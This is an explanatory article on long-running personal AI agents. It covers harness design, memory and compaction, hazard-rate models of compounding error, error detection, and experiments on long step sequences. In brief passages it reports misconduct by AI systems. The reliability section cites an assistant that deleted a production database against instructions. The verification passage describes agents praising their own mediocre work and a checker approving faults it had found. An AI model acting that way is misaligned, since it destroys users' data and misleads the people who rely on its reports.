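# AI agents that run for months and adapt to personal data: capabilities, reliability and evaluation

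## What it means for an agent to work for months

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it observes something, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and uses the result to start the next round. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent booking a flight may repeat this loop dozens of times before it reports back, whereas a chatbot waits for the user after each answer.

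Most agents so far have worked on tasks that end within minutes or hours. In the autumn of 2026, several companies released agents that manage a person's affairs for as long as the person keeps the agent. OpenAI presented Dots on September 29, and it works towards assigned goals around the clock, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Anthropic followed in October with Claude Duet, a research preview for professionals and small-business owners, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, passed 10 million downloads in little more than a month, according to figures from the data firm Sensor Tower cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. By early December, OpenAI was opening Dots to paying users outside the United States, according to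 Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026). None of these products has been in service for a year yet.

### How an agent runs

An agent's model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. It supplies tools, memory, schedules, retries and limits. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the text and calls the model again.

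Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company separated the harness from the agent's records. At first both ran in one container, an isolated software environment on a server, and when the container failed, the whole session was lost. Now a log of every event is stored outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last entry. This is merely convenient for a job that takes an afternoon, but over six months some machine will almost certainly fail, and an agent without such a log would have to start its job again.

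A harder limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Instructions, messages and tool results all take up space in it. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, though the decline is more gradual in some models than in others. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, doubts that a 24-hour run will fit into any window developers currently plan.

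The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces an agent's older history with a summary so that the history fits in the context window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops repetitive tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the manual for a British government institute's testing software, lists two cruder methods. One deletes old tool results, and the other keeps a set percentage of the messages.

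Compaction discards information before anyone knows which details will matter later. Anthropic calls these decisions irreversible for that reason, unless the harness also stores the original. They can also be hard to inspect. In OpenAI's service for developers, compaction starts automatically once the text passes a set size (200,000 tokens, or word fragments, in the company's sample code) and produces an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. A supervisor who wants to know what was lost months earlier would need the full log.

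Some harnesses clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a handoff note. Anthropic needed these resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work early as it neared its perceived context limit, even with compaction. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and Anthropic dropped the resets. An agent that runs for many months will probably change models at least once, and a harness tuned to the old model's weaknesses may not suit the new one.

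Agents continue their work across these breaks using persistent memory, meaning notes or records that they store outside the context window and read back in later sessions. Without it, each session starts with no knowledge of the earlier ones. When Claude played the video game Pokémon, it kept maps of explored areas and running tallies over thousands of steps, and after each reset it read its notes and continued from where it had left off.

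Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that a long-lived agent sleeps most of the time, and that "always-on" describes the user's experience. An event wakes the agent, which does a stretch of work (a run), saves what happened and goes back to sleep. The harness for such an agent has five main parts: an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Without the inbox, two events that arrive together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

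According to its documentation, OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, wakes the agent on a timer, every 30 minutes by default, and has it read a short checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the program discards. Users can choose a fresh session for each wake-up, which cuts the text the model has to process from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000, but the agent then can't see the earlier conversation. Claude Duet can check its user's accounts every few hours, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

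The operating period is the calendar time for which one agent stays in charge of one continuing job. The contents of its context window, the harness process and even the model may change during that time, but the assignment and the stored record remain.

### A running coach

Suppose a runner asks an agent to plan 26 weeks of training for a race. The coach has three sources of data: a watch that records runs, heart rate and sleep, the runner's messages, and a calendar. The plan has five runs a week, so 130 runs over 182 days. At the end of week 10 the runner writes that a calf hurts. The coach cancels the next three weeks of running, 15 runs in all, and has to rebuild the remaining 65. (These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the counting easy.)

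The coach makes 182 morning decisions about whether to keep the day's plan. It also reviews 115 completed runs, sets 26 weekly schedules and rebuilds the plan once, for a total of 324 decisions. On a 30-minute timer it would also wake 8,736 times, or about 27 times per decision. Most wake-ups should lead to no action, but the coach has to judge each time that none is needed. If the watch records several nights of bad sleep and the coach fails to ask about them, the runner sees no sign of the mistake.

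The injury makes this a single job rather than a series of weekly ones. Before it, a fresh agent with last week's figures could write next week's schedule nearly as well. In week 20, the coach has to know that the runner hurt a calf in week 10 and started running again in week 14, and how much running the leg has tolerated since. An outdated note that reads "has a calf injury" would lead the coach to hold the runner back for no reason. If compaction has dropped the injury altogether, the coach may add distance too fast.

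### Four meanings of "long"

Claims about long-running agents mix up four quantities.

The best-known is the human working time of the task, from which comes the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR insists that this measures a task's difficulty and says nothing about how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor can short tasks add up to a long one: METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. (METR marks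 its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.)

The number of dependent steps, the hours of uninterrupted running and the operating period are separate measures. Dependent steps are actions that go wrong if an earlier one did.

The coach scores very unevenly on these. If a human coach spent two hours on the first plan, 20 minutes on each weekly revision and two more hours after the injury, the work would total about 13 hours over half a year. By contrast, in an experiment by an engineer at Anthropic, one agent designed a web page while another criticised it, for 5 to 15 rounds, and the longest runs took four hours.

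| | Running coach (assumed figures) | Anthropic's web-design runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | About 13 hours in all, at most 2 for any one piece | Not measured |
| Steps | About 1,600, at five tool uses per decision; only some depend on earlier ones | 5 to 15 rounds, each of many steps |
| Uninterrupted running | A minute or two | Up to 4 hours |
| Operating period | 182 days | Up to 4 hours |

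An agent's operating period can differ greatly from the length of its tasks. An agent that takes 40 minutes to repair a fault that would take an expert two days has completed a long task in a very short operating period. One that forwards invoices to an accountant every Friday for three years has a very long operating period but has done hardly anything difficult. Running for a month is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a month of skilled work. A high time horizon is also weak evidence that the agent will still be following its instructions in week 20.

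Dependent steps are the hardest of the four to count. The coach's decision to allow a rest day in week 3 doesn't affect week 20, but the injury report does, through the cancelled runs, the return date and the new distances. That chain may be only a dozen steps long, with weeks between steps.

### Three ways of adapting to a user

The coach should adapt to each runner. It can do this by reading stored notes, applying a learned rule to a fixed set of options, or retraining the model.

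Stored notes change what the model reads without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this method developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the system saved facts during a conversation, mostly when given a strong cue such as a request to remember something, and those facts went stale. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that writes notes itself, drawing on past chats. The 2026 version also revises notes as time passes, which is what the coach's calf note needs. For example, it updates a note about a planned trip to Singapore in July to record that the user took the trip.

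Anthropic offers developers a similar process, also called dreaming. It reads an agent's memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicate and outdated entries, and builds a new memory alongside the old one (The Decoder, *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*). Developers can let the changes through automatically or review them first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Notes can hold procedures as well as facts. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a reusable procedure a skill, which may include checks and steps for recovering from errors.

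A learned rule chooses from a list of actions that someone wrote in advance. Each evening, the coach might send a reminder, propose another time, or stay silent. For each option *a* in each situation *s*, the rule keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the chance that the runner trains the next day. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another to improve its estimates. The fixed list limits the damage a bad choice can do, but the rule learns slowly. It takes nearly 400 trials of each option to distinguish one that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time with conventional statistical confidence, and this runner provides only 182 evenings. This gives designers good reason to pool data from many users.

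Retraining alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The runner's history would then influence every answer without any note to consult. It would also be much harder to correct. A user can delete a line about a calf injury from a file, whereas nobody can find that line in the weights. (A company that trains its next general model on many users' conversations is doing something else, since the result is the same for everyone.)

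Judging by their makers' descriptions, today's general assistants rely mainly on notes. Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and Dots on GPT-6 Astra, both general models, and Duet imports the memory from a user's existing Claude account. OpenAI says Dots learns from feedback, but it could do this using notes alone. Learned rules are more common in health programmes that choose when to prompt a person.

### Demonstration and sustained operation

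A demonstration shows that an agent can do something at least once, under conditions the demonstrator chose. Sustained operation means that the agent keeps doing the job, and evidence of this has to meet stricter standards.

If a company publishes only its best run of 50, readers learn little about the other 49. METR guards against this kind of selection by running every task in its suite six times independently and scoring all the runs, but its tasks are measured in hours. Live presentations also offer some protection, because nobody can discard a bad take afterwards. Dots, for example, stumbled several times on stage.

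Evaluations of long-running agents should record how much people helped. Duet asks for permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. That is a sensible safeguard, but some of the agent's good record will be due to the user refusing permission. If one agent's owner corrected it 40 times in six months and another agent never needed correcting, identical results don't show that the two are equally reliable. When Dots does background research without an assignment, it can read connected apps but can't send messages or change anything, so months of that work would provide little evidence of how well it does those things.

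Someone then has to check the result, and the agent that did the work is a poor choice. Anthropic's engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. In one comparison, a single agent built a video-game maker that looked about right on opening, but the game ignored the player's input and the interface gave no sign of where the fault was. A separate checking agent helped after several rounds of adjustment. In early runs, it had found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. The engineer judged the finished programs personally and reported the failures, which makes the account more useful than most, but it is still a builder's report on a few chosen examples. In Duet, only the user, not the agent, can mark a task as complete, though a user can easily approve a forecast without noticing the error in it.

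For the running coach, a demonstration would be one well-made plan for the weeks after the injury. Evidence of sustained operation would require a study that follows, say, 200 runners to day 182 and includes all of them in the results, even those who gave up in week 3. The study would log each correction by a runner or the company's staff, and physiotherapists with no stake in the product would judge the plans for returning to training. It would also need a comparison group on an ordinary plan to interpret the number of injuries, because runners get hurt under human coaches too.

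## The theory of how errors add up over a long run

Suppose a job has *H* dependent steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *r*, its per-step reliability, given that the earlier steps were right. Each step multiplies the probability of success so far by *r*, so the whole job succeeds with probability *r*ᴴ. Mathematicians call this a geometric model.

Small error rates add up quickly under this formula. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time, but completes 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete about ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate.

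The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the job. Some controlled tests come close to these conditions. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, while the rest showed a threshold or a sudden drop.

### From steps to a half-life

Real work rarely divides into countable steps, so the continuous version of the model uses time instead. Its hazard rate λ is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If λ is constant, the chance of getting through a time *t* without failing is exp(−λ*t*). This chance falls to a half after about 0.69/λ and to a quarter after twice as long.

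Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this curve describes AI agents. The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), in which METR introduced time horizons, and covered 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR had fitted an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers to each agent's results. Ord's curve has only one and fitted about as well overall, though Ord ran no formal test. Time here means how long a task takes a human, so on Ord's account an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life.

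Ord's explanation is that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and the agent has to complete all of them. This also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, its chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's is only 25%. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, however finely one divides the task.

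By the same reasoning, the horizon at success rate *p* equals the 50% horizon times ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), a factor of 0.322 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

The 5.2-hour estimate for 80% success looks too high. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The formula predicts 93 minutes for 80%. At the measured ratio, a 16-hour horizon for 50% success would correspond to an hour and a half for 80%. The formula did better for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicting 19 minutes against a measured 15. Nobody has checked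 the 14-minute estimate for 99% success against measurements because, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, their data are too thin to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

### Unequal tasks and changing hazards

The formula can be wrong partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of all tasks, and a 50% chance on the other half. On average, it fails 25.5% of one-hour tasks. If every task had that same hourly hazard, the agent would complete 9% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 46%, nearly all of them easy ones. The hazard within each task stays constant, but because the hard tasks mostly fail early, the average failure rate falls from 25.5% in the first hour to 1.4% in the eighth, which makes the agent appear to become safer as it goes on.

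Ord raised this possibility in a footnote. Less than a year later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted the METR results with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), in which *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls over time if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

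Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ enormously elsewhere on the curve, as these calculations for a 16-hour horizon show:

| Hazard during a task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 20% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Rising (*k* = 1.5) | 7.5 hours | 57 minutes | 0.4% |

A falling hazard raises the expected success rate on very long tasks but makes 99% reliability harder to reach on short ones. This conclusion depends on the choice of curve. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

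A falling curve may also be no evidence of what happens within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of METR's type, unless it is very steep, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Even a hazard that rises within every task could produce it, given the right mixture of difficulties, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

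Zhao's solution is to run each task several times. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once, because both involve two hours at the same hazard. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour task is harder than two separate one-hour runs, because failure is more likely in its second hour than in its first. If the hazard falls, the two-hour task is easier.

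When Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, no model showed a falling hazard with statistical confidence. In the older of two data releases, all five frontier models showed signs of a rising one. In the newer release, three of the five models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches showed a rising hazard, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

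The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. The results would look the same if two-hour tasks were more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. The paper gives good reason to doubt that hazards fall as a task goes on, but much weaker evidence that they rise.

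Both have plausible mechanisms. The running coach may learn in the first weeks that its runner never trains on Thursdays, and make fewer mistakes from then on. But an error can also change what the agent reads later. Suppose the coach records in week 11 that the injured calf has healed, when the runner had only written that it felt better. Every later plan based on that note would be wrong, even if it followed sensibly from it. Per-step reliability doesn't capture these errors, because it describes only steps that follow correct ones.

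### A long exam or a maintained machine

The geometric model assumes that a single error fails the whole job. Ord took the good fit of the constant-hazard curve as a hint that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than they would under a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting themselves, although Ord notes that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

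Agents have learned some of this. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, and the later model o1 in only 2 of 32. The most common failure of o1 was to give up too early. (It was also failing at harder tasks.)

The exam is a poor comparison for most of the work an agent does over months. If the coach enters Tuesday's run on Wednesday, the runner can move it, and the mistake doesn't affect the following month. Engineers who maintain a lift or a power station expect faults, and they care about how often faults occur, how long they go unnoticed and how much damage they do before someone repairs them. An agent with a continuing job should be assessed in the same way. An agent that spends three months building one piece of software is closer to the exam, because a bad design decision in the first week may be very hard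 to reverse in the twelfth.

Suppose the running coach also manages the runner's meals, appointments and messages to a physiotherapist, and takes 40 consequential actions a day for 180 days, or 7,200 in all. If each action is 99.9% reliable, the coach makes 7.2 errors on average. The chance that it makes none is 0.999⁷²⁰⁰, or about 0.07%, so it almost certainly fails under the rules of the exam.

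If a person or an automated check catches and repairs 90% of the errors before they do harm, the coach still makes as many errors as before, but an average of only 0.72 remain. The chance of no lasting error rises to about 49%. If 99% are caught and repaired, that chance is about 93%.

| Reliability per action | No errors caught | 90% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically zero | 0.07% | 49% |
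| 99.9% | 0.07% | 49% | 93% |
| 99.99% | 49% | 93% | 99.3% |

The average number of lasting errors is the number of actions times (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*), where *r* is the share of actions done correctly and *c* is the share of errors caught and repaired. Cutting either the error rate or the share of errors left unrepaired to a tenth therefore cuts lasting errors to a tenth. For a company that builds on someone else's model, detection and repair usually matter more because they are easier to improve. The company can't retrain the model, but it can compare the user's calendar with their training plan every night and keep a copy of everything the agent overwrites.

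How quickly errors are corrected also matters. The coach makes an error every 25 days on average. If each error lasts a day, an average of 0.04 uncorrected errors are in effect at any time. If each lasts a month, the average is 1.2, so the runner is usually following at least one piece of bad advice, even though every error is eventually corrected.

Checks also create extra work. A checker that catches 99% of errors but wrongly flags 1% of correct actions would raise about 72 false alarms over the 180 days, compared with seven real errors. If the person running the agent had to investigate every alarm, they might soon start dismissing them.

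It is also hard to measure *c*. Some errors are silent failures, which the agent reports as successes or which nobody notices when they happen. Counts of known errors leave these out, so an owner who divides repaired errors by known errors will overestimate *c*. One remedy is to plant errors and see how many the checks find.

### Actions that nobody can undo

All of this assumes that errors are repaired in time. Some errors can't be reversed, such as a message that discloses the runner's medical history to the wrong person. Others can be reversed only for a while. If the coach schedules a Sunday long run too soon after the injury, anyone can correct the plan on Friday, but by Sunday the runner may have hurt the calf again.

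Suppose two of the coach's 40 daily actions are irreversible, or 360 over the whole period. At 99.9% reliability, the chance that all 360 are right is about 70%, and later checks can't raise it. Even if the checks catch 99% of the reversible errors, the chance of no lasting error is about 65%, compared with 93% when every action was reversible.

The remedy is to have the runner approve these actions before the agent carries them out. If this stops 90% of the irreversible errors, the chance recovers to about 90%. The runner then has to approve only two actions a day, and having to approve all 40 would probably make the runner less careful with the two that matter. Claude Duet's permission rule follows this logic.

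Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They therefore measure how often an agent breaks its constraints and how severe the violations are, then multiply the two to estimate risk. They leave this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could otherwise score well.

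The chances calculated for the coach have the same weakness. A 93% chance of no lasting error sounds good if the other 7% is misplaced rest days, but it would be unacceptable if the 7% were training through a stress fracture.

### Checkers that share the agent's blind spots

The other weak point is the checker. If two checkers each catch 90% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. This would raise the coach's chance of no lasting error from 49% to 93%. But if both checkers miss the same errors, the chance stays at 49%. And if every copy of a model misses the same 5% of errors, adding more copies as checkers can't raise the chance above about 70%.

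METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent that fails a task will often fail again if it retries. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. Switching to another model may not help much either, since Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

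This evidence is indirect. Part of the agreement arises because some tasks are harder for all models, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A model that can't plan a return from injury might still notice that the plan has two runs on the same day. But a copy of the coach's model would probably also take "the calf feels better" to mean "healed" and approve the resulting plan.

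A useful checker therefore needs information or methods that the agent lacks. The watch can show that the runner slowed sharply after two kilometres, regardless of what the coach has noted about the calf. A fixed limit on weekly distance doesn't depend on interpreting the messages, though it would miss an unsuitable plan within the limit. The surest check on the misread message itself is to ask the runner whether the calf has healed, before the coach records that it has.

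## Experiments on long sequences of steps

The geometric model assumes that per-step reliability is constant, but in many experiments it falls as a run goes on. The agent may become less accurate because the text in its context window grows, or because that text contains its own earlier mistakes. Alternatively, per-step accuracy may hardly change, and long jobs may fail simply because they have more steps.

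### A running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake comes from carrying out the steps. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "alone" is 46 and "cable" is −32, the total after both is 14.

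A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. One earlier mistake therefore can't lower the score of every later turn.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time without writing out any reasoning, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The models had almost no trouble over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them. They struggled when they had to keep a running total while also looking numbers up.

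To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text contributed to the drop. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone over 100 turns, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

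A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the most probable way. After a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a fairly probable continuation.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right answer rather than to continue the text, and because the software removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history.

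Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their previous total didn't reliably remove it either, because the checks used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The test was the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the large DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. A later estimate for harder work points the same way. *Think Fast* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at 2.4 minutes, far below the nearly five hours that METR measured with reasoning and tools. (The tasks differ, and the lower estimate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 94 minutes.)

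Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models failed attempts before they solved problems from eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new mistakes had a similar structure to the old ones. Neither telling the models about the errors nor having them successfully check the attempts fully removed the effect. A model can perhaps ignore its old answers when it adds up words, but a failed attempt at the same problem may be harder to ignore.

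An agent that keeps a record often has to build on its earlier answers. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 ledger records without reasoning. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the correct number before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

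### Shortening the context

If earlier errors cause later ones, deleting old text should help. In the running-total task, Gemma3 12B did last longer when it could read only its most recent turns. But in that task, the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In other tasks, deletion can remove useful information. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and notes that clearing the failed attempt also discards the information about why it failed.

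*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, by the software engineer Shubhra Mittal, found the opposite in a study of 10,664 runs by nine models. The agents had to keep account balances, track a variable as its value changed, edit a short string, and follow a hidden chain with a tool. For every task except the hidden chain, Mittal gave the agents the same operations in three formats: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a summary of the current state, or all in one message.

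Doubling the number of operations cut the odds of success (successes per failure) by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one. With everything in one message, the odds fell by about 33%, which was indistinguishable from the full-history result, although success was lower to begin with. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

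The results are stronger evidence that careless shortening can cause failures than they are for that conclusion. Shortening a history also removes information, so an agent may fail because it no longer has something it needs. Putting all the operations in one message doesn't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of length either, since a message with 32 operations is longer than one with two.

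Other experiments also suggest that what an agent's history retains after compression matters more than how much it retains. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), agents passed fewer tasks as the compression window shrank. Their chance of succeeding in all three attempts fell faster than their chance of succeeding at least once, so they became less consistent before they lost the ability to do the tasks. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a command line, describes a setting that made 98.3% of full summaries fail and left the agents with a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

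Mittal's study has serious limits. It has a single author, the tasks are synthetic, and the models are small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models were perfect at two steps, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16. But the best model at 16 steps, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded only 7% of the time at four. Compounding errors can't explain that rise, which is probably due to the small number of trials.

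Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and calls this a rising hazard. But this average seems to include steps after an agent had gone wrong, which a hazard rate leaves out.

The study's projections do not follow from its own formula. It reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. It also projects 24% success over 100 steps, for which the formula gives practically zero. No single reliability could produce both projections, because the eight-step task would need about 90% per step and the 100-step task nearly 99%.

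### Longer versions of realistic tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that tests agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. It measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions an optimal policy would need, so that an agent's inefficiency does not make the task count as longer. For example, finding and buying headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an agent takes 50 actions.

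The benchmark lengthens tasks by adding depth or breadth. Depth adds necessary steps to a single task, such as checking permissions before changing a file. Breadth combines separate tasks, such as finding out what customers think of a brush and then looking up the cost of two orders. Combining tasks raises the intrinsic horizon, but looking up the second order doesn't depend on looking up the first, so breadth is a weaker test of long chains.

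In all four domains, success fell abruptly once tasks passed a certain length. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 4%. However, the models wrote each robot plan in full before the simulator carried it out, so they could not observe and correct mistakes. For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes may have been lucky, which would make the shortest tasks look easier than they are and exaggerate the later fall.

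Agents failed 1,995 of the 3,132 runs. A language model acting as judge sorted the failures into seven categories, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with cases like these:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames a database's columns, and the agent keeps using the old names |
| Instruction | The user asks for new permissions on all files "except those of mine", and the agent changes every file |
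| False assumption | The agent takes for granted that every table has a creation-date column |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent buys a refurbished item although "new only" is still in its context window |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
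| Memory limitation | The agent loses figures from the top of a long list when its history outgrows the context window |

Planning errors were the most common, at 65% of the GPT model's failures and 47% of the Claude model's. The Claude model more often misread its environment, while the GPT model more often ran out of memory.

These shares are less certain than the number of runs suggests. Two people labelled the same 40 failed runs, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.84 against one human annotator, also on 40 runs, which is about 2% of the failures and too few to test the rarer categories. It is also unclear which models produced the results, because one chart's caption names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

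The judge found history error accumulation in only 0.1% of the operating-system failures, or about one run, and in none of the failures elsewhere. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues reviewed labelled failures from three other agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. Both counts depend heavily on judgement. If an agent clicks a dead link ten times, one reader may call it a planning error and another an accumulation of earlier mistakes.

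### Tests of current models

The best models of 2026 still succeed less often on longer sequences of steps. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a working web application whose code they can't read and an editable copy with features missing. The agents have to restore the features by trying out the original. Some features depend on others, since a user can't edit a card before creating one. When the number of missing features in a chain of dependent features rose from one to eight, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% to 64% and Claude Opus 5's from 96% to 32%.

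If Opus 5 restored each feature with the same 96% reliability, it would restore all eight about 72% of the time. The measured 32% is far lower, but small differences in the single-feature rate change the prediction considerably, and a true rate of 87% would give 33%. The agents also spent less effort examining the original for each feature as the chains grew longer. Some of the decline may therefore come from how they divided their work, which the geometric model does not include.

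Language models can sometimes complete long sequences of dependent steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a digital fingerprint, in 196 dependent tool calls. A single wrong bit would have made the result incorrect. The harness made the arithmetic reliable by sampling operations repeatedly and comparing the answers, so the success was partly due to these checks.

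### Steps, text or earlier errors

Earlier errors are the best-supported explanation for falling accuracy per step. Sinha and colleagues varied the errors while holding the number of turns fixed, and Serval changed a single number. Both found that earlier errors lowered accuracy in models without reasoning, and *Contextual Drag* extends the finding to a wider range of models and problems. No one seems to have published a repeat of the planted-error tests on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the size of the effect in today's best agents is unknown.

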